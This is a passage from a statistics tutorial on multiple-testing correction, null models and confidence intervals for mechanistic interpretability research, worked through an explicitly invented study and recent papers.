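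*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that checking minimality one component at a time can be misleading, because a circuit may break when any single component is removed but still work when several are removed together. This could happen if two components cancel each other out. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit claims that includes null baselines and stability across random seeds. Its auditing tool credited a toy explanation of an IOI circuit for null baselines but marked it down for not trying multiple initialisations.

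### Calibrating a measure on synthetic data

Researchers can also test the measure on data where they know the right answer. Houghton and colleagues did this for their split of word representations into a word part, a class part and an interaction (whatever is specific to, say, "walk" as a verb). Their measure flags a part as present if the part's 95 percent interval excludes zero, so it should flag an absent part about 5 percent of the time.

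They generated 252,000 sets of artificial representations without a model, setting the size of each part directly. The measure flagged absent parts in 3.6 to 6.5 percent of runs, depending on the part and the number of observations. The highest rate was 14 percent, for the class part in representations with only 8 dimensions. At the widths of the language models they studied, the rates ranged from 0 to 8 percent. Making the variation between contexts fifty times larger than the variation between words and classes did not raise the false-positive rate.

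They also checked sensitivity, because a measure that never flagged anything would have few false positives too. When they set the interaction to 10 percent of the total, the median estimate was 10.1 percent, and the measure flagged the interaction in every run with at least 768 dimensions and 24 observations per word and class. Their overlap measure was less sensitive, detecting a planted overlap in 89 percent of runs with 2,048 dimensions but only 9 percent with 8.

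This calibration helped them interpret a surprising result. They trained small networks on an artificial language that contained no interaction, yet the measure detected an interaction in 45 percent of the runs with a non-linear activation function. Since the measure's false-positive rate is near 5 percent, most of these interactions were probably real and created by the networks. An interaction inside a language model therefore doesn't prove that the language contains one.

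Korznikov and colleagues showed that explained variance is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true directions in its data. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained autoencoders to recover them. One common type of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions.

The invented group could check its intervals with a quick simulation. It would simulate effects with a true mean of zero, using the variances assumed earlier for seeds, prompts and residuals, and count how often each type of interval excludes zero. An interval that treats all 1,000 effects as independent would exclude zero about 60 percent of the time. The t-interval over five seed means would exclude it about 6 percent of the time, slightly above the expected 5 percent because all five models share the same prompts.

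### What null models cannot settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many proposed improvements to interpretability methods, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This answers researchers who may object that bad explanations call for better methods rather than more statistics. Shuffling labels or randomly rotating activations requires no retraining, so these tests take little compute and can be run even on large models.

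A stronger objection is that these tests would stifle early research. The paper accepts this and exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. A group can report an interesting site without a null model if it presents the site as a lead.

Researchers can also choose a null model that is easy to beat. A circuit that outperforms random edges may do no better than random complete paths, and a probe that beats shuffled labels may do no better than one on an untrained network. Shi and colleagues warn that their own tests can be misused this way. A paper should name its null model and explain why it is a serious alternative to the claim.

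Rejecting a null model doesn't establish which mechanism is present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a tiny system in which the input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets $B$ to zero, $A$ alone still gives the right output every time, and $B$ does the same if $A$ is set to zero. Either node looks like a perfect circuit and would easily beat a circuit that always outputs 0. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

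A different intervention separates the explanations. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1, the real system always outputs 1. The explanation that uses only $B$ predicts that the output will still follow the input, which is wrong when the input is 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only $A$, so only the circuit containing both nodes remains. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until they find such interventions, they should report every circuit that fits the evidence equally well.

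## How do Holm's method and its alternatives limit false positives?

A good null model can give the invented group a trustworthy p-value for one site, but the group tests 12 sites. If no site has an effect and the tests are independent, each test still has a 5 percent chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46 percent. A scan of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would produce an average of 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives if no head had an effect, whether or not the tests were independent.

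### Two error rates

Corrections for multiple tests apply to a family, the set of tests over which researchers control an error rate together. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling this share as a less strict alternative to the FWER. If a study declares $R$ results significant and $V$ of them are false, then

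$$\text{FWER}=P(V\ge 1)\qquad\qquad \text{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

where $V/R$ is taken as zero if nothing is significant. Suppose a scan finds ten significant heads and one is a false positive. Under the FWER this is a failure, exactly as it would be if all ten were false. Under the FDR it is a tenth of a failure. If no head has an effect, every positive is false and the two rates are equal.

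Controlling the FWER suits a claim that would fail if any one result behind it were wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the FDR for screening, where researchers want many candidates and can tolerate a few false positives before a second round of tests. A paper that names one layer as the place where a behaviour arises should therefore control the FWER, but controlling the FDR is enough when listing heads for follow-up work.

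### Three procedures on the same p-values

Suppose a family has $m$ tests with p-values sorted from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$, and the group wants an error rate of at most $\alpha=0.05$. Each test's null hypothesis is that the site has no effect, and rejecting it means declaring the effect significant.

- Bonferroni's method rejects every hypothesis whose p-value is at most $\alpha/m$.
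- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and rejects only the hypotheses before it.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le k\alpha/m$, then rejects the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values.

Suppose the group had named four sites before seeing any data, and got p-values of 0.0048 (from the t-test on its five seed means), 0.014, 0.030 and 0.21. The last three are also invented.

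| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0048 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.21 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Hypotheses rejected | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Holm's method rejects one more hypothesis than Bonferroni's because it compares 0.014 with 0.05/3 instead of 0.05/4. Benjamini-Hochberg also rejects the hypothesis with a p-value of 0.030, but it controls a weaker error rate. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some miss their own thresholds. If the second p-value were 0.027 instead of 0.014, it would exceed its threshold of 0.025, but the method would still reject that hypothesis because 0.030 meets its threshold.

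All these results depend on the family having four members. If it included all 12 sites, the threshold for the smallest p-value would be 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, under both Bonferroni and Holm, and 0.0048 would be slightly too large to pass.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two treatments for heart attacks in 421 patients. One family had 15 comparisons, including deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095. The original report claimed lower mortality without any correction. Bonferroni rejects three of the 15 hypotheses, as Holm's method would, and mortality is not among them. Benjamini-Hochberg rejects four, including mortality, because 0.0095 is below 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013.

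Holm's method has the largest advantage over Bonferroni when several effects are strong, because each rejection loosens the next threshold. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives an example with ten independent tests. Four have no effect, four have effects of six standard errors, and two have effects of three. The probability of detecting both of the smaller effects is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's method.

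### Why Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate

Holm proved in a few lines that his method keeps the FWER at or below $\alpha$, even though its thresholds are looser than Bonferroni's.

Let $m_0$ be the number of null hypotheses that are actually true. Each of them has a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less with probability at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

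$$P(\text{some true null has } p\le \alpha/m_0)\;\le\; m_0\times\frac{\alpha}{m_0}=\alpha$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, then, every true null hypothesis has a p-value above $\alpha/m_0$. When this happens, only the $m-m_0$ false hypotheses can come before the first true one that the method reaches, so at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain at that step. The threshold there is $\alpha$ divided by the number remaining, which is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The p-value is larger than that, so the method stops without rejecting any true null hypothesis.

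The proof does not assume independence, because the bound on the sum holds however the events are related. Holm's method is therefore valid for 12 sites in the same models, however strongly their effects are correlated. However, each p-value must be valid by itself. If the group had treated its 1,000 patching effects as independent, Holm's method could not have made the resulting p-values valid.

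The original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the tests of true null hypotheses are independent. Tests on adjacent layers of a residual stream probably violate this assumption, because most of one layer's content passes to the next. Interpretability researchers still often use the method across layers. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) applies it across the layers of each model, and so does *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), which counts each seed as one observation per test. Statisticians have extended the guarantee to certain kinds of positive dependence, which may well cover tests across layers, but researchers should say that they are relying on this extension.

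A variant called Benjamini-Yekutieli controls the FDR under any dependence by dividing each threshold by $1+1/2+\dots+1/m$, which is 2.08 for four tests. On the invented p-values it would reject only one hypothesis, fewer than Holm's, even though Holm's method controls the stricter error rate.

### Adjusted p-values

Instead of moving the threshold, researchers can adjust the p-values and compare them with 0.05. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, defines an adjusted p-value as the smallest significance level at which a method would reject the hypothesis, given the whole family. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggested that researchers may have neglected Holm's method because it was described as a sequence of rejections and not in terms of p-values. They therefore restated it as an adjustment:

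$$\tilde p_{(k)}=\max_{j\le k}\;\min\bigl(1,\;(m-j+1)\,p_{(j)}\bigr)$$

For the four invented sites, Holm's multipliers are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the adjusted p-values are 0.019, 0.042, 0.060 and 0.21. Two are below 0.05, as before. The Bonferroni adjustment multiplies every p-value by 4, which gives 0.019, 0.056, 0.12 and 0.84.

The formula has two safeguards that don't change the results for these p-values but can for others. The minimum caps each adjusted value at 1, since a probability cannot be larger. The maximum is a running maximum, so no adjusted value can be lower than the one before it.

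| p-value | Multiplier | Product | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 4 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.016 | 3 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

Holm's method rejects nothing here, because the smallest p-value, 0.015, exceeds its threshold of 0.0125. But multiplying the next p-value, 0.016, by 3 gives 0.048, which is below 0.05. A researcher who reported only these products would call that site significant and the site with the smaller p-value not significant. The running maximum removes this contradiction by raising 0.048 to 0.060, the product for the smaller p-value.

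Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, tested whether six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can choose a useful physics experiment. They found that their code for Holm's method omitted the running maximum, and that some of their stored significance values could exceed 1 when every difference was zero. They disclosed both faults, excluded the values and made no claims of adjusted significance.

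Withholding the claims was better than publishing them, though a correct adjustment takes only a few lines of code once the original p-values are valid. The paper instead reports pointwise 95 percent intervals, meaning that each has 95 percent coverage by itself. One table gives intervals for 24 accuracy differences, from four prompt changes in each of six models. Ten exclude zero. If none of the prompt changes had any effect, about 1.2 intervals would exclude zero on average, so some of the effects are almost certainly real. The largest gains, such as 14.2 percentage points (interval 8.7 to 20.5), would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 24 comparisons, but a gain of 2.4 points (0.3 to 4.9) would not.

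Adjustment also raises the lowest p-value that a limited number of null draws can give. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of deleting a direction from a model's activations with the effects of deleting 500 random directions. Applying Holm's method to its eight primary tests raises the minimum from about 0.002 to 0.016. All eight reported adjusted values are at most 0.02, close to that minimum.

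### The max-statistic method for correlated sites

Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence because they allow for the worst case. When tests are strongly correlated, this makes them too strict. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall-Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence*, explain that many strongly dependent tests contain only as much information as a smaller number of "effective" tests. If the $m$ tests form $B$ independent blocks, and the tests within a block always give the same result, the threshold needs to be only

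$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/B}\approx\frac{\alpha}{B}$$

If neighbouring layers were so alike that the group's 12 sites behaved like four independent tests, the threshold would be 0.0127 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0042, and the site with the lowest p-value, 0.0048, would pass. If the 12 sites were independent, the threshold would be 0.0043, barely higher than Bonferroni's.

Researchers rarely know the blocks. Westfall and Young's max-statistic method doesn't require them because it estimates the dependence between tests from the data. For a study with several independent units, such as training seeds, a version based on sign flips works as follows.

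1. Compute a test statistic at every site, such as the mean effect divided by its standard error. Using this ratio instead of the raw mean keeps noisy sites from dominating the maximum.
2. Draw a random sign for each unit and multiply all of that unit's effects by it, using the same sign at every site.
3. Recompute the statistic at every site and record only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, or go through every pattern of signs.
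5. For each site, the adjusted p-value is the share of patterns, including the observed one, whose largest statistic is at least as large as the statistic observed at that site.

Using the same sign at every site preserves the correlations between sites. If two layers move together in the data, they also move together in every flipped version, so the second layer rarely raises the maximum. Independent sites each add another chance of a large value, so the maxima are higher.

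*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this to a scan of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The experiment patched activations from a prompt describing one demographic group into a prompt describing another and measured how the model's predicted survey answers changed. Robbani defined the groups in six ways, such as by age and political party, and used 12 pairs of groups for each definition, with 20 questions per pair. Because questions within a pair are not independent, Robbani flipped signs for whole pairs, using all 4,096 possible patterns. The clearest effect had a p-value of 0.002. A scan over layers does not account for the six definitions, but a further Bonferroni correction for those would raise the p-value only to 0.012.

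In the same study, Robbani looked for attention heads that represent groups as similar when their real survey answers are similar. Robbani built the null distribution by repeatedly shuffling the group labels and recording the highest correlation among 1,024 heads. Its 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on how the groups were defined, so a highest correlation of 0.35 would have been unremarkable. With the real labels, the highest correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and all six were significant.

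The method corrects the p-value but not the effect size. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.0155). When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data or one set of prompts and scored it on the rest, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32.

The method needs two assumptions. The first is that flipping the signs leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged when no site has an effect. This alone guarantees control of the FWER only when every null hypothesis is true, which is called weak control. The second, subset pivotality, is that the joint distribution of the p-values at sites with no effect is the same whether or not other sites have effects. With both assumptions, the method controls the FWER whichever null hypotheses are true, which is called strong control. Meinshausen and colleagues show that subset pivotality holds in standard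 designs where each p-value uses only the data for its own site and a shared set of labels. It can fail in other designs, such as tests of every pairwise correlation between sites, where the tests share data. Romano and Wolf developed related methods that don't require it.

A stepwise version has more power. After rejecting the hypothesis at the top site, the researcher removes that site and recomputes the maxima over the remaining ones. As in Holm's method, each rejection makes the next hypothesis easier to reject. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives a general proof that such procedures control the familywise error rate under two conditions. The critical values must never become stricter as rejections accumulate, and each step must control the error rate in the case where all the false null hypotheses have already been rejected.

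Meinshausen and colleagues also proved that, as the number of tests grows, the single-step version approaches the best threshold possible if the dependence between the tests were fully known. The theorem assumes that the tests fall into independent blocks that are not too large, and that few effects are real. This is encouraging for a scan of 1,024 heads but guarantees little for 12 sites.

The invented group cannot use the method at the level of training seeds, because flipping signs across five seeds cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, even after adjustment. It could flip signs by prompt within one model, but the result would cover only that model. For claims about the training recipe, the group can still apply Holm's method to its t-test p-values.

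### Intervals for several sites at once

Holm's method changes which effects count as significant but does not change the ordinary confidence intervals. If the group reports twelve 95 percent intervals, each misses its true value 5 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one misses is about 46 percent if the intervals are independent. A set of intervals is simultaneous at the 95 percent level if every interval contains its true value in at least 95 percent of repeated studies.

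The simplest way to construct such a set is to give each of $m$ intervals a confidence level of $1-\alpha/m$, which is 98.75 percent for four sites. With five seeds, this raises the critical t-value from 2.78 to 4.31. The table shows both kinds of interval for the four named sites. The means for sites B to D are also invented.

| Site | Mean effect | Holm-adjusted p-value | Pointwise 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
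|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.019 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.08 to 0.42 | −0.01 to 0.51 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.03 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.46 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.29 | −0.19 to 0.39 |

With all 12 sites in the family, the simultaneous interval for site A would run from −0.02 to 0.82.

Holm pointed out that his method cannot give narrower simultaneous confidence intervals than Bonferroni's. A confidence interval consists of the values that a test would not reject, so constructing several together means testing every combination of candidate values as if it were the true one. Each test assumes that all the hypotheses in the combination are true, so there are no false ones to reject first, and the smallest p-value has to meet Bonferroni's threshold of $\alpha/m$.

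Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) used Bonferroni-corrected bootstrap intervals in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They changed a model's internal representation of a fact and measured how much more this affected the answer when the task required the fact. They also measured how much later activations contributed to that difference. Taking both measurements for three facts in two models gave 12 comparisons. An ordinary 95 percent bootstrap interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled results. Dividing the 5 percent error among 12 comparisons leaves 0.417 percent for each, half of it in each tail, so the corrected intervals ran from the 0.2083rd to the 99.7917th percentile.

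Percentiles this extreme need many resamples. Mohapatra and Bassett drew 10,000, which leaves only about 21 beyond each end of an interval. They also resampled just 12 groups of prompts, a problem that more resamples would not solve. For normal data, these intervals would be about three quarters as wide as the matching t-intervals. The conclusions still hold because the smallest of the 12 effects was 5.96 logits, with a pointwise interval from 5.52 to 6.37.

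For another set of 24 comparisons, Mohapatra and Bassett based the intervals on the largest standardised deviation in each bootstrap resample, much like the max-statistic method. But they kept the critical value at or above the Bonferroni value from the t-distribution, which is about 3.7 for their 16 groups. This protects against a bootstrap that makes the intervals too narrow, but it also means that correlation between the comparisons can't make the intervals narrower than Bonferroni's.

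Intervals and adjusted p-values can disagree. At site C, the pointwise interval excludes zero but the adjusted p-value is 0.060, because only the p-value accounts for the other three tests. At site B, Holm's method rejects the hypothesis of no effect but the simultaneous interval just includes zero, because the rejection at site A loosens Holm's threshold for site B without narrowing the interval.

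Before seeing the results, the group should choose the method it will base its claims on. It should also label every interval as pointwise or simultaneous. For example, Mohapatra and Bassett label the intervals in their figure of task-specific effects as pointwise, and use corrected intervals to judge which effects are significant. If the group claims only that certain sites have an effect, Holm-adjusted p-values beside pointwise intervals are enough. If readers will use the intervals to judge several effect sizes together, the intervals should be simultaneous.

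For site C, the group could write "0.20 (pointwise 95% t-interval over 5 training seeds: 0.03 to 0.37; Holm-adjusted p = 0.060 across four sites; not significant after correction)". For site B, it could report the adjusted p-value of 0.042 and the simultaneous interval of −0.01 to 0.51. Readers would then know that the effect at site B only narrowly passes the chosen test and that its size is very uncertain.

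## Which tests belong together, and when is correction needed?

The invented group's best site has a p-value of 0.0048. That same p-value passes Holm's method in a family of four planned tests (adjusted p = 0.019) but not in a family of 12 scanned sites (adjusted p = 0.058).

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), reports a result whose significance depends on how the tests are grouped. The paper applies Holm's method to three different groupings. Its test of whether an effect of position differs between models has a p-value of 0.0059. This is significant in a family of six primary tests, where the threshold is 0.0167, but not in a single family of every contrast in the paper.

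### Grouping tests by the claim they support

A workable rule is that a family should contain every test that could have led the researchers to make the same claim. In the 12-site scan, they would have written "this site supports the correct answer" about any site that was significant, so all 12 tests belong together. If they had committed to four sites before seeing the data, only those four tests could have led to the claim. Those tests would be confirmatory because they test a hypothesis fixed in advance, and the researchers would report the other eight as exploratory, meaning that they were used to search for hypotheses.

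Correction is needed when success in any one test is enough for the claim, but not when the claim requires every test to succeed. Suppose the group will call a site important only if patching it has an effect and that effect is larger than a random direction's. If the claim is false, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the group can call the site important only if the test of that hypothesis gives a false positive. With both tests run at 0.05, the chance of this is at most 5 percent, so no correction is needed.

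*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), a study of competing pathways in language models, applies the Holm correction separately to 12 tests of single-component effects and 12 comparisons with random directions. This is reasonable if a component must pass both tests. If passing either were enough, all 24 tests should be corrected together.

The rule also explains why replications don't enlarge a family. A replication gives the claim another chance to fail, provided the researchers would have reported the failure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* rejects the widest grouping it considers, partly because that grouping counts a replication as a new test and so penalises a hypothesis for being tested again.

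### Layers, metrics, models, prompt sets and unreported scans

The tests in a scan over layers form one family if the paper will name whichever layer stands out. If a paper scans the layers for two behaviours and makes a separate claim about each, each scan can have its own family. If it instead claims that at least one of the two behaviours has a special layer, the tests from both scans belong in one family.

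Each additional metric adds a test at every site. If the group measures both the logit difference and the probability of the correct answer at 12 sites and reports whichever looks clearer, the family has 24 tests, and correction raises a p-value of 0.0048 to 0.115. Naming the logit difference as the primary metric keeps the family at 12. The probability is then a robustness check, which the group should report whether or not it agrees with the primary result.

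When a study covers several models, which tests belong to the same family depends on whether the claim is about the models' average or about each model. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), which studies how models treat statements whose truth depends on one another in a circle, averages four models into one number for each of 56 logical structures. The test of the mean of those 56 numbers is in the same family as one other contrast. Tests of individual models form a separate family because they support separate claims.

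The same rule applies to prompt sets. *Regimes* (2026) evaluates a loop that automatically revises an AI system, using five splits of a pool of 500 questions. Two splits had p-values below 0.05 (0.006 and 0.039), but only the first is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 for five tests, so the paper claims one significant split. Even that count is hard to interpret because the splits share questions.

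A scan belongs to the family if a positive result would have been published, even if the paper omits the scan. Suppose the group had first scanned 48 attention heads, found nothing and moved on to the 12 sites. If it would have published any head that passed, the family has 60 tests, and multiplying the p-value of 0.0048 by 60 gives 0.29. Debugging runs that could never have led to a claim don't count. Readers can't work out which scans were run, so the paper has to list them.

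### How the passive-exposure study defined its families

Zheng and colleagues, who tested whether irrelevant text in a prompt shifts a model's choices, divided 158 tests into eight Holm families. The study measures behaviour, not internal activations, but interpretability researchers face the same problem of grouping. These are the three largest families:

| Question | Tests | Number | Threshold for the smallest p-value |
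|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text shift choices under each prompt format? | 6 formats × 2 directions × 6 model summaries | 72 | 0.0007 |
| Does changing the format change the shift? | 4 contrasts × 2 directions × 6 model summaries | 48 | 0.0010 |
| Do product reviews shift choices? | 2 contrasts × 6 model summaries | 12 | 0.0042 |

The six summaries are five models and their average. The two directions are accounts of things going badly and accounts of things going well.

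Zheng and colleagues grouped the tests by question, which fits the rule, because whether an effect exists under a given format and whether it changes between formats are different claims. Correcting for all 72 tests in the family may be stricter than their main claim about formats requires, because that claim concerns only the five-model averages, which account for 12 of the tests. The other 60 matter if the paper also makes claims about individual models.

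They disclose that they defined the families retrospectively, but one close result suggests that they didn't choose favourable ones. Telling the models to evaluate external information critically weakened the effect of negative accounts by 5.23 percentage points, with a pointwise interval from 1.28 to 9.84. The Holm-adjusted p-value was 0.067 in a family of six tests, which covered two placements of the instruction and their average, each in two directions. All three negative-direction tests had this adjusted value, so the unadjusted p-value for the average must lie between 0.011 and 0.017. If they had put only the two averages in the family, the adjusted value would have been at most 0.033, and they could have claimed significance.

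When a paper divides its tests into several families, Holm's method limits the error rate to 5 percent within each family. Zheng and colleagues state that it does not control the rate across the whole paper. With eight independent families and no real effects anywhere, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 34 percent.

### Choosing a site and testing it on the same data

Correcting the p-value does not correct the best site's estimated effect, which is still exaggerated, and more so when more sites are tested. The largest of 12 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.6. With a standard error of 0.07, the largest estimate among 12 sites with no effect would therefore average about 0.11. If every site had a true effect of 0.28, the largest estimate would average about 0.39. With 144 attention heads, the average exaggeration rises to about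 2.6 standard errors.

The exaggeration is smaller when one site's effect is much larger than the others, since chance then has little influence on which site ranks first. It is also smaller when sites share errors, as when one model happens to have large effects at every site.

The largest estimate may not be the best supported. In three of Robbani's scans over layers, the layer with the largest mean shift was not significant after correction, while a layer with a smaller, steadier shift was. For groups defined by race and religion, shifts of 0.0030 and 0.0026 failed the corrected test, but one of 0.0010 passed. Robbani concludes that reporting the means alone would have produced three wrong locations. "Wrong" is a little strong, because failing a test does not show that the larger shifts were unreal, but they were less well supported.

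### Choosing on some prompts and testing on others

The usual remedy is to choose the site on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. Chance effects specific to the first set do not carry over to the second. A claim about the same trained models then needs only one test, on the second set.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this with 144 attention heads and a copying task. The ranking of the heads hardly changed between the two sets (rank correlation 0.974). The five heads with the largest effects on the first set had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability) on the second. Random heads averaged 0.029 nats, and random heads from the same layers averaged 0.051.

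This result rules out luck with the first set of prompts, but removing the five heads might damage performance on any task. The paper therefore repeated the ablation on arithmetic. The effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than the effect on arithmetic, but the same difference for random heads ranged from −0.130 to 0.163 in the middle 90 percent of draws. The paper calls its evidence that the heads have a specific role in copying suggestive, and does not rule out that removing them disrupts the model in general.

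New prompts also offer little protection if they closely resemble the old ones. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses one set of names and sentence templates to choose heads and another to measure their final effect. It takes the replacement activations from a third set of prompts, so the final examples influence neither the choice of heads nor the intervention.

A second set of prompts also doesn't help if researchers chose components by the wrong quantity, because an association can hold on new prompts and still be a poor guide to what an intervention will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected autoencoder features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability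 of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analyses and label it post hoc, which is the right way to present an exploratory result.

If prompts are scarce, researchers can rotate which data they use for selection and which for scoring. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does this in four folds, choosing a layer and an intervention strength on some of its 24 concepts and scoring them on the rest. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the combined score describes the selection procedure more than any one layer.

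Held-out data also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. *Regimes* uses the same held-out questions to accept or reject successive revisions, each building on those accepted earlier. The paper warns that this can inflate false positives even though no revision trains on the questions directly.

The main weakness of splitting the prompts in a five-seed study is that both sets go through the same five models. Under the variances assumed earlier for the invented study, if all 12 sites have the same true effect and independent errors, choosing the best site on all 200 prompts would overstate its effect in new models by about 0.12. Choosing it on 100 prompts and measuring it on the other 100 would still overstate the effect by about 0.09, because most of the chance variation comes from the seeds. A group making a claim about the training recipe should therefore keep the correction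 for 12 sites or test the chosen site in newly trained models.

### The case for and against correction

Statisticians disagree about how much correction is appropriate, and interpretability has no settled convention. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits as a contribution statisticians could still make.

Family-wise control suits claims about a specific site, but in small studies it misses many real effects. Those misses are hard to avoid when the goal is to name one site with confidence, but they make family-wise control a poor choice for a scan meant to find candidates.

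*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues for controlling the false discovery rate in scans of autoencoder features, which researchers test by the hundreds or thousands. It compares each feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that mimics the feature's correlations with other features but has no link of its own to the label. The paper suggests that researchers can report that at most 10 percent of its 129 discoveries are false. This overstates the guarantee, which limits the expected share of false discoveries over repeated studies, so the share in any one list can exceed 10 percent. The guarantee also doesn't cover a single feature that researchers pick from the list for their abstract.

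The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected routine adjustment in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that adjustment treats chance as the default explanation for what researchers observe, which he thought was a poor premise for studying nature, and that it reduces false positives only by missing more real effects. There is some support for this argument in interpretability, since patching almost any site in a trained network changes the output at least slightly.

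However, not adjusting works best when readers can see every result. They can allow for the size of the scan if they have all 12 effects and their pointwise intervals, but not if they see only the largest effect. Rothman's position therefore gives good support for publishing the whole scan without correction, but little for naming its best site in an abstract.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima proposed a different approach in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). They fit a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects at different sites as draws from a common distribution. In the simplest version, with $m$ as the mean over sites and $\tau$ as the standard deviation of the true effects, the estimate for site $j$ becomes

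$$\hat\theta_j = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}\,(\bar e_j - m)$$

This shrinks each estimate towards the mean, noisy ones the most. Suppose the 12 sites average 0.15 and $\tau$ is 0.10 (also invented). With a standard error of 0.07, the best site's estimate falls from 0.40 to about 0.32. Shrinkage directly reduces the exaggeration, whereas Holm's method would have left the estimate at 0.40.

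Shrunken estimates depend on the assumed distribution of effects. If one site carries the behaviour and the other 11 do nothing, a normal distribution fits badly and may shrink the one real effect too much. Twelve sites also give only a rough estimate of $\tau$, and the model cannot account for scans left out of the group. Shrunken estimates are useful beside the originals, particularly for ranking sites, but they don't guarantee a particular error rate.

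### Adding data until the result is significant

Testing the same hypothesis repeatedly as data arrive also creates a family, with one test per look. Suppose a group checks for p < 0.05 after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 prompts and stops at the first success. If there is no effect, it will still claim one about 14 percent of the time. A group that trains five seeds, finds a p-value of 0.07 and trains five more has taken two looks, which gives an error rate of about 8 percent. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is practically certain eventually. The effect is also exaggerated, because the group tends to stop when chance has inflated the estimate.

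The simplest solution is to fix the number of seeds and prompts in advance. A group that may want to extend the study can plan two analyses and test each at the 0.025 level. If it did not plan the extension, it can treat the first five seeds as exploratory and test the hypothesis on the new seeds alone.

### Confidence sequences

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity allows any number of looks. It replaces the confidence interval with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval $C_n$ after every observation $n$. If $\theta$ is the true mean,

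$$P(\theta\in C_n \text{ for every } n\ge 1)\ge 1-\delta$$

An ordinary 95 percent interval is guaranteed to contain the true mean with 95 percent probability only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, and all of them contain the true mean at once with probability at least 95 percent, so the researcher can stop at any point, for any reason, without losing the guarantee.

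The simplest version divides the permitted error among the looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the half-widths are

$$\text{fixed } n:\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\qquad \text{any } n:\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\quad \delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

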